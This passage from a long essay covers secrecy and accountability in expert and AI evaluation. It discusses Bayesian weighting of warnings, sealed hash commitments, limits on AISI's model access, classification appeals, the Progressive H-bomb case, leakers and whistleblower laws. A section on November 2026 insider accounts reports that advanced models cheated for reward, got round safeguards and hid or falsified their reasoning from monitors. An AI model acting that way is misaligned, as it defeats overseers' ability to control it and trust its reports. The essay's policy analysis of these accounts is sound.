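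Premise 3, that only the experts see the evidence, is sometimes true, but secrecy doesn't require it. A government can hide evidence from the public and still show it to a committee or an outside reviewer. Mokrosinska relies on such committees, but admits that their members may be reluctant to embarrass their own party's ministers and that they depend on the officials they oversee for information. Her remedies include giving the opposition a real share of the seats and letting a small committee pass what it learns to a larger one. The claim is therefore a fair criticism of particular arrangements, such as a classified test that one agency both designs and grades, but not of secrecy in general.

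Experts who work in secret can also be accountable to the wrong people. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, calling him a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. He had to explain himself and was punished, so he was accountable in a sense. But a scientist who watched this would have learned that it was risky to give the government unwelcome advice, when the public needs advisers it can't check to be willing to give it.

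### Indirect checks on an expert

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track record. Secrecy hides most of the arguments, and credentials don't help much when everyone in the dispute has them. That leaves agreement from other experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record.

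An expert's track record is the most direct evidence of whether to trust them. Goldman pointed out that a layperson who can't judge an expert's claim when it is made may easily check it later. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether one happens on the predicted day. Oppenheimer's committee gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance within five years, and the United States tested one after three. That counts modestly in the committee's favour. The committee also wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade. They tested a bomb that used fusion in 1953 and a more advanced one in 1955, but the forecast was too vague to be marked right or wrong. Experts who work in secret should give numbers and dates so that others can check their forecasts later.

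Moral and strategic advice is harder to evaluate. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government had declassified the General Advisory Committee's report, judged the committee's opposition to building the bomb basically correct. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer himself had changed his position after Teller made a technical advance in 1951, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb.

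Checking an expert's interests means asking what the expert gains from each answer. A company that declares its own model safe to sell has an obvious interest in saying so. If it admits that the model is dangerous, the admission deserves more weight if it costs the company sales, and less if it also serves as advertising. But an interest doesn't prove that someone is wrong. Teller, for example, wanted a bomb to work on, and he was right that scientists could build it.

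Agreement among assessors helps only if they could have disagreed. Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence that the guru is right, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

To illustrate these checks with invented numbers, suppose a citizen thinks, before hearing from anyone, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Of 100 models like this one, she would expect 20 to be dangerous and 80 to be safe.

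An alarmist assessor issues warnings for 90 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of safe ones. Of the 100 models, he warns about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 48 of the 80 safe ones. Only 18 of his 66 warnings are correct, so a warning from him should raise her estimate that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

A careful assessor also warns about 90 percent of dangerous models, but only 10 percent of safe ones. She gives 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so her warning should raise the estimate to 18 out of 26, or about 69 percent. Both assessors catch the same share of dangerous models, so the difference comes entirely from their false alarm rates.

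The calculation is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the estimate before the warning, *t* the share of dangerous models that an assessor warns about, and *f* the share of safe ones, the new estimate is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same rule covers silence and second opinions.

| What the citizen hears | Her new estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The alarmist warns | 27% |
| The alarmist tests the model and gives no warning | 6% |
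| A careful assessor warns | 69% |
| A careful assessor tests the model and gives no warning | 3% |
| Two careful assessors warn independently | 95% |
| Two careful assessors warn, but the second copies the first half the time | 80% |
| Two careful assessors warn, but the second always copies the first | 69% |
| Two careful assessors disagree, having worked independently | 20% |

It would take six independent alarmists, all warning, to move her further than one careful assessor does.

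She can do this calculation only if she knows roughly how often each assessor is wrong. If a testing body publishes its warnings but not the models it cleared, she can't estimate how often it raises false alarms. If it publishes no verdicts at all, she can't tell an alarmist from a careful assessor, and a warning from either should leave her somewhere between 27 and 69 percent confident that it is right. Keeping a dangerous method secret harms public judgment much less than keeping the verdicts secret, because people need the verdicts to judge how reliable the assessor is.

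### Sealed commitments

An assessor who can't yet publish a finding can still make it checkable later. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, and two years later he revealed the Latin sentence they spelled. Nobody could steal the idea in the meantime, and he could prove he had it first.

The modern version uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash, nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the document or create a second document that matches it. The assessor writes the finding, publishes its fingerprint, and releases the document when it is safe. Readers then compute the document's fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

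A reader may be able to guess a short finding from its fingerprint. If the document contains only the word "dangerous", the reader can compute the fingerprints of "dangerous" and "safe" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the assessor adds a long random number to the document before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the number along with the finding.

Anthropic did this in April 2026 for unrepaired flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the company's 135-day limit ran out on 20 August.

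A matching fingerprint proves that somebody had written that exact document by the time the fingerprint appeared. Anthropic could not, for example, discover an impressive flaw in July and pass it off as one it had known about in April. If OpenAI and Anthropic published a fingerprint when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December, they could prove the date of the discovery in the same way, without identifying the algorithm.

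A fingerprint doesn't prove that the document is true, complete or representative. A false report can have a valid fingerprint, so someone still has to test whether the reported flaw is real. An assessor could also seal ten predictions and reveal only the three that came true. To prevent this, assessors should number their commitments, set a date for opening each one and explain any that stay sealed.

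Commitments don't help anyone who has to decide before the documents come out. But over several years, they could give secret evaluators the track record that outsiders need. A testing body could seal a numerical forecast for every model, such as a 30 percent chance that criminals will use it in a major attack within a year. Once the forecasts were unsealed, people could check how often the events given a 30 percent chance had happened.

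### How independent the AI evaluators are

Several bodies test leading AI models, and their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they could have reached different verdicts. Evaluators who rely on the same company for access, use the same test questions, or accept the company's account of how to get the best performance from its model may all miss the same danger.

These evaluators also depend on different people. METR needs good relations with the companies it reviews, and the American testing centre has come under White House influence. AISI belongs to the British government, which has no direct stake in defending American officials' decisions. It can therefore give a useful second opinion on an American test, but only if it has access to the models.

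In September 2026 that access came into doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies had launched new models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. According to Politico, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

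Officials gave two reasons. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. That concern is reasonable for an unreleased model that is good at hacking, but less so for models the companies had just launched. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the other reason, that "they're American companies".

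Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds, citing Politico, that the companies did not object and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report in The Telegraph on 11 October that the White House had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give AISI early access. By 10 November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a week before OpenAI launched it.

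The pause was short, but it could have misled anyone who was relying on AISI's silence. In the invented example, if a careful assessor tests a model and gives no warning, the estimate of danger falls from 20 percent to 3 percent. If the assessor gives no warning because it never received the model, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. A citizen who doesn't know about the refusal will think the model is much safer than she has reason to. AISI could prevent this by publishing a list of the models it asked for, the ones it received, and the dates, none of which would help an attacker.

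American officials wanted to test first, which does no harm if AISI starts without knowing their verdict. If the Americans hand over their conclusions along with the model, British testers may look in the same places and miss the same problems, making their verdict less independent. Two testing bodies could avoid this by each recording its verdict before reading the other's.

AISI's access still depends on the goodwill of the companies and, in practice, of a foreign government. The public found out about the September request only because people familiar with it talked to a reporter.

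## Correcting misuse of secrecy through courts, insiders and time limits

Leaks like the one that exposed the White House's request can catch officials who keep secrets without good reason. So can appeals, lawsuits, confidential reports to a regulator and expiry dates on secrecy. All of these have to counter the incentive to withhold too much, which is usually the safer choice for officials and managers.

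### Why officials withhold too much

Suppose an official has to review 1,000 old documents, one of which could help an enemy. She may get the blame for that one if she releases them all. If she withholds them all, the public loses access to 999 harmless documents, but nobody outside knows what was in them, so nobody complains about her. Reading each one carefully might take months and would benefit people she doesn't know, such as historians and voters.

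Koppuzha (2017), in *Secrets and Security*, adds that classifying a document is easy, that agencies use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts, and that oversight is weak. The penalties also favor secrecy. A court sentenced Stephen Kim, a State Department expert on North Korea, to 13 months in prison for leaking a classified report to a journalist. American rules allow agencies to punish staff who deliberately classify too much, but agencies hardly ever do.

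Insiders have complained about overclassification for decades. In 1956 a Defense Department report found that it had "reached serious proportions". In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board thought the government could cut its classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. In 2004 two senior officials responsible for classified information said that almost half of classified documents were overclassified.

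Appeals provide firmer evidence than these estimates. Anyone may ask an American agency to declassify a specific document. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor, rather than groups that campaign for openness, yet the panel has usually ordered the release of at least part of what it reviewed.

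| Period | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2012 | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Financial year 2018 (145 documents) | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Financial year 2019 (88 documents) | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Financial year 2024 (33 documents) | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The figures up to 2012 count cases and come from Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*. ISCAP (2019) published the figures for 2018 and 2019. The latest figures are in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the government.

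These percentages show that even reviewers from the same government often don't uphold another official's refusal. They don't show that officials wrongly classify most documents, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents are so old that secrecy may have been justified at first but pointless by the time of the appeal.

The panel is also very slow. In the 2024 financial year it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling, received 34 new ones and had about 1,200 waiting. That was a net reduction of 24, and at that rate clearing the queue would take roughly 50 years. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that appeals routinely take more than a decade, which is too long for most journalists, and that one retired Air Force officer had filed 424 of the 1,195 appeals then pending. The panel doesn't publish reasoned opinions, and agencies don't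 treat its decisions as precedents, so an agency that loses an appeal over one document can still refuse to release a similar one.

### The Weapon of Openness

Too much secrecy may also harm the people who rely on it. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a democracy that keeps fewer secrets will, over time, become stronger than a rival that keeps more. He took the title from Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He accepted that this access also gives information to adversaries, but argued that the society would still benefit overall.

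His argument depends on a distinction between ordinary errors and "cherished" ones. An engineer can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people have staked their money or reputations on a cherished one. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a conference, where strangers can join in. In a secret project, the critic can appeal only to colleagues and superiors, so whoever has more political strength tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, and an organisation that gets used to them carries the habit into its next project.

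Kantrowitz answered the apparent counterexample of the Manhattan Project, which was both secret and successful, by arguing that secrecy works for a while. The project recruited scientists from open universities, who brought their habits of criticism with them, and the war discouraged people from abusing secrecy to advance their careers. He thought the results would have been very different if the United States had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system.

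Critics have several good objections, starting with how few examples the essay offers. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without obviously getting worse, perhaps because customers eventually punish them for bad ones. The National Security Agency has worked in secret since 1952 and apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. It is also hard to show that secrecy makes agencies steadily worse rather than doing a fixed amount of harm, partly because secret agencies can hide their failures.

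Kantrowitz's argument also concerns rival countries that compete for decades, whereas a poisoner can use a published recipe without a healthy scientific culture. The argument is therefore much stronger for opening up tests, budgets and the reasoning behind decisions than for publishing methods of attack. AI companies have cherished errors too, since a laboratory that has told investors its safeguards work has a reason to avoid evidence that they don't. During METR's visit to Anthropic, one outsider found weaknesses that the company had missed, which is a small piece of evidence for Kantrowitz's argument.

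### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons secret unless officials declassify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment somebody conceives it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* explains. The government read the Act as covering even information that a private citizen had worked out from public sources.

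Howard Morland, a freelance writer, said he had done that. The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, had asked him to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. On 27 February the magazine sent his article to the Department of Energy to have the technical facts checked. The department answered that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

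Judge Robert Warren blocked publication the next day and held a fuller hearing on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Some of the facts were already public, but he had found no published account that put them together correctly.

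Warren based his decision largely on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which no court could reverse. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons.

Before ruling, Warren proposed that five mediators with security clearances (two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer as chair) have ten days to negotiate the deletions. The parties didn't agree to this, and he issued the injunction, the first of its kind that he knew of in American history.

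The court heard part of the case in closed session. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then couldn't tell their clients what they had heard.

Meanwhile, the secret kept turning up elsewhere. In a June talk recorded by MPR (1979), Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said that a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found an official report at the public library in Los Alamos, the home of the American bomb. Officials had declassified the report, and it had been on the open shelves for at least three years. By Knoll's account, the government admitted that the report contained more secrets than Morland's article. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, officials classified his written answer, so the defendants couldn't read that either.

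Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a Madison newspaper published the letter in full on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The Progressive, which by then had spent $150,000 on lawyers, printed Morland's article in November.

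The case is a discouraging example of a court reviewing secrecy. Warren read affidavits from eminent scientists on both sides and concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite opinions. He declined to appoint his own experts because he thought they would only add more opinions. With no way to settle the facts, he compared the worst outcome on each side. A judge who does this will favour secrecy whenever the government describes a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Warren should have put more weight on how much the article would raise the chance of disaster, given how much was already public.

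The injunction also shows that a court can do little about a fact that others can rediscover. It delayed publication by about six months. Warren was right that time can matter, but the physics of the hydrogen bomb could not be changed in those months. The lawsuit also helped confirm that Morland had the physics roughly right, and it made a small magazine's article famous.

None of this proves that the public needed the details. Warren reasonably thought that people could debate nuclear policy without them, and Oppenheimer had said much the same in 1950. Knoll mainly wanted to show that the system of secrecy didn't work, and the government's own actions did much to show it. A law that made dangerous AI research secret from birth would face the same difficulty more often, because a language model can now search and combine scattered papers far faster than Morland could.

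### Sagar on courts, legislators and leakers

The government dropped the case before an appeal court could rule on the injunction, so the limits of such orders stayed unclear. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that judges lack the information and expertise to say how much harm a disclosure would do, so they usually defer to the government. Appleby adds in *Grey zone* (2014) that judges who regularly hear only the government's side in closed sessions may come to share its outlook.

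Courts that defer to agencies on secrecy can make its misuse worse. Koppuzha compares two American appeals courts. One has held that an agency acting against someone on secret grounds should give that person some sense of the evidence, through an unclassified summary or a lawyer with a security clearance. The other requires no disclosure of classified evidence, so an agency can escape criticism by classifying more. Abe Mashal, a former Marine, spent four years on the government's no-fly list without learning why.

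Legislators have stronger powers in theory, but they can't ask for a document they don't know exists. Sagar also thinks they are too partisan and often can't tell which secrets matter. That leaves leakers, who know what is in the files. *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in the CIA's own journal, notes that Sagar sees a mismatch between Congress, which should regulate secret activity, and the leakers and reporters who do.

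Leakers fail in a different way, because they are unelected and hard to hold to account. They may be acting on a grudge or in a party's interests, and the public can't tell a fair selection of documents from a misleading one. Sagar expects the result to be a battle of leaks and counterleaks that breeds paranoia. He also concedes that those willing to risk prison by disclosing secrets under their own names are often "difficult people", very sure of their own judgment and impatient with compromise.

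He nevertheless thinks an illegal leak can be morally justified, if it meets five conditions.

1. It reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
3. It doesn't threaten public safety out of proportion to its benefit.
4. It discloses as little as possible. Appleby explains that the leaker should also use the least drastic route, for example by complaining internally before going to the press.
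5. The leaker comes forward by name, so that the public can judge the motive.

Sagar relaxes the fifth condition for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, because fear of punishment might otherwise keep everyone silent. But he wouldn't give leakers of national security secrets any legal protection, even if they met all five conditions.

Appleby finds it contradictory to treat leaks as the only check that works while offering the leaker nothing but a possible prison sentence. She also objects to the first condition, because Sagar counts conduct as wrongdoing only if it breaks both the letter and the spirit of the law. Edward Snowden revealed a surveillance programme that may have been legal under a vaguely worded statute, yet the public clearly had an interest in knowing how the government had read that statute. Asking a leaker to decide what the spirit of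 the law requires also replaces an accountable official's judgment with the leaker's. When a leaker stays anonymous, Sagar relies on journalists to filter the material, but they also have their careers and sales to consider.

Snowden is a hard case for the other conditions too. Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy, thought Snowden met most of them, since he gave his name and supplied official documents. Intelligence officials disputed how much harm he had done, and he released much more than the evidence of bulk collection. He also stayed abroad and refused to defend his actions in court. At a 2009 hearing in another leak case, federal judge T.S. Ellis said he could accept someone breaking secrecy law to save the country, provided the person then faced the consequences. Sagar makes an exception for anonymous leaks, which implies that he disagrees.

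Aftergood also thought Sagar gave up on institutions too early. The appeals panel has overruled many agencies. In the 1990s Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, made decades of nuclear secrets public from inside the government. A 1992 law forced the release of millions of pages about President Kennedy's assassination, often over the agencies' objections.

These successes are real but mostly concern the past. Congress acted on the Kennedy papers 29 years after his assassination. Sagar's pessimism is more convincing for a programme that is still running, although even then a court case can help a little. Within two months, the lawsuit over the White House's AI testing framework produced a list of the withheld records, but none of the records themselves.

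### Reporting an AI hazard without publishing it

Sagar wrote about officials who find that their government has abused its power. An employee of an AI company is more likely to find something that is dangerous but may be legal, such as a model that keeps escaping its controls. Publishing the details could help an attacker, but if the employee says nothing, everyone remains exposed to the danger. Whistleblower laws can protect an employee who instead tells an official in confidence.

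The table compares the two main sets of rules in force with a bipartisan bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors |
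| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues who can investigate | The company, national authorities or EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the company |
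| Does it protect going public? | No | In some circumstances | No |

An employee in California or the EU may therefore report many hazards to officials without publishing them. Under SB 53, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law.

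Most of the gaps concern which people and which disclosures the laws protect. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its special protection excludes contractors, as well as engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only if they report a suspected breach of law. The EU protects a much wider range of people, but they must also point to a breach. Ignoring a known danger may qualify, because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

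EU law also protects people who go public if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger, or if officials haven't taken appropriate action on their report within three months (six in some cases). The deadline gives officials a reason to read the report. An employee who goes public need not reveal everything. Someone who has found a way round a model's safeguards could announce that officials have ignored a serious weakness for three months, and keep the method private.

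None of these routes suits a government employee with doubts about the classified testing of AI models, because California's attorney general has no general right to see federal secrets and the EU directive does not change national rules on classified information. An employee of the National Security Agency can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting intelligence director at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed, which led them to demand it.

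### The insider accounts of November 2026

Some employees have taken their concerns to the press. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

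The sources gave general reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include getting round safeguards. Monitors rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

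Both companies replied. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

This article would be almost useless to an attacker because it contains no working method and doesn't say which safeguard failed. It would be much more useful to a legislator, who could ask each company how often its internal models had escaped their controls in the past year, who has the power to stop a training run, and whether that person has ever done so. She would have had less reason to ask before the article appeared, because laws and public debate have concentrated on models that companies sell.

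The accounts are much weaker as evidence of how dangerous the models are. Readers can't tell how many of the sources work on safety, how many of their colleagues disagree, or how often the failures happened. The two dozen sources could speak for most of the companies' safety researchers or for a worried minority, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the claim that unreleased models can escape control doesn't rest on anonymous sources alone, because such models were behind the public attack on Hugging Face in July.

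The accounts do poorly by Sagar's conditions. The sources didn't clearly allege an abuse of power, publish documents or give their names. But he designed those conditions for people who break the law to reveal state secrets. These sources may have broken a confidentiality agreement, and they disclosed very little that could hurt anyone, so it would be unreasonable to demand the same proof of wrongdoing from them.

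SB 53 does not protect these sources for speaking to Axios, though it protects a safety employee who tells California's attorney general the same things in far more detail. Voters need the general warning, but employees who give it to the press do so at their own risk. Without waiting for a new law, the companies could have an outside body survey all their safety staff anonymously and publish the percentage who think the next model is safe to release.

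### Expiry dates

Appeals, lawsuits and leaks all depend on someone contesting a particular secret, whereas an expiry date ends secrecy automatically, at least in principle.

American officials are supposed to choose a date or event for declassification when they classify a document. Records of lasting historical value lose their protection automatically after 25 years, unless an exemption applies. Agencies can get narrower exemptions at 50 and 75 years, and ISOO (2026) lists those the appeals panel has approved. Information born secret under the Atomic Energy Act has no expiry date.

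The exemptions usually cancel out the later deadlines, according to LLRX, so agencies keep some records secret more or less forever. A record that has reached its deadline may still have to wait for a reviewer. The State Department has begun to use AI for this work and had reviewed 450,000 diplomatic cables that way by June 2024, according to a report by ISOO. The report also covers an inspection of nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify. Eight had faults, including one that failed to set proper dates or events for declassification.

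Twenty-five years is far too long for most AI secrets. If the government kept a 2026 test result secret until 2051, the model would have been obsolete for decades, and any decision the result might have informed would be long past. The defence task force of 1970 suggested a maximum of five years for scientific and technical information, but no single limit suits AI, because some dangers pass in weeks and others last for generations. A better rule would tie each review to whatever ends the danger. The intervals below are only illustrative.

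| What someone is withholding | What ends the danger | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a software flaw | Most users have installed a fix | A month after the fix, or every 90 days if there is none |
| Questions in a secret test | The tester stops using them | On the day the test is retired |
| Names of companies with early access to a model | The model goes on general release | On the day of release |
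| A weakness in widely used encryption | Users have replaced it, and old messages no longer matter | Every year |
| A method for making a virus more dangerous | Possibly nothing, though a vaccine might reduce it | Every five years |

A weakness in encryption needs to stay secret longer than an ordinary flaw because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn the weakness. Biological methods can require the longest secrecy, since a technique that defeats a vaccine may still work decades later. It may also become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper and AI models help with the difficult steps.

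The default on the review date should therefore depend on the hazard. For a patched flaw or a retired test, the details should come out automatically unless a named official signs an extension and gives a reason. That would reverse the incentives of the official with 1,000 documents, because she would have to do extra work only to keep something secret. For a dangerous biological method, a missed deadline should send the file to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision, and should never lead to release. The report on the library shelf in Los Alamos shows why. Officials had it classified again in May 1979, a year after they had moved it off the open shelves, but that couldn't make anyone who had read it forget what it said.

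The same approach could work for companies. SB 53 sets no date for publishing the parts that developers remove from their safety documents. A company must keep the full text for five years, but after that it could lawfully destroy the removed parts before anyone outside had read them. California could instead require the company to review each redaction every year, publish whatever is no longer dangerous, and report how many passages it is still withholding and why.
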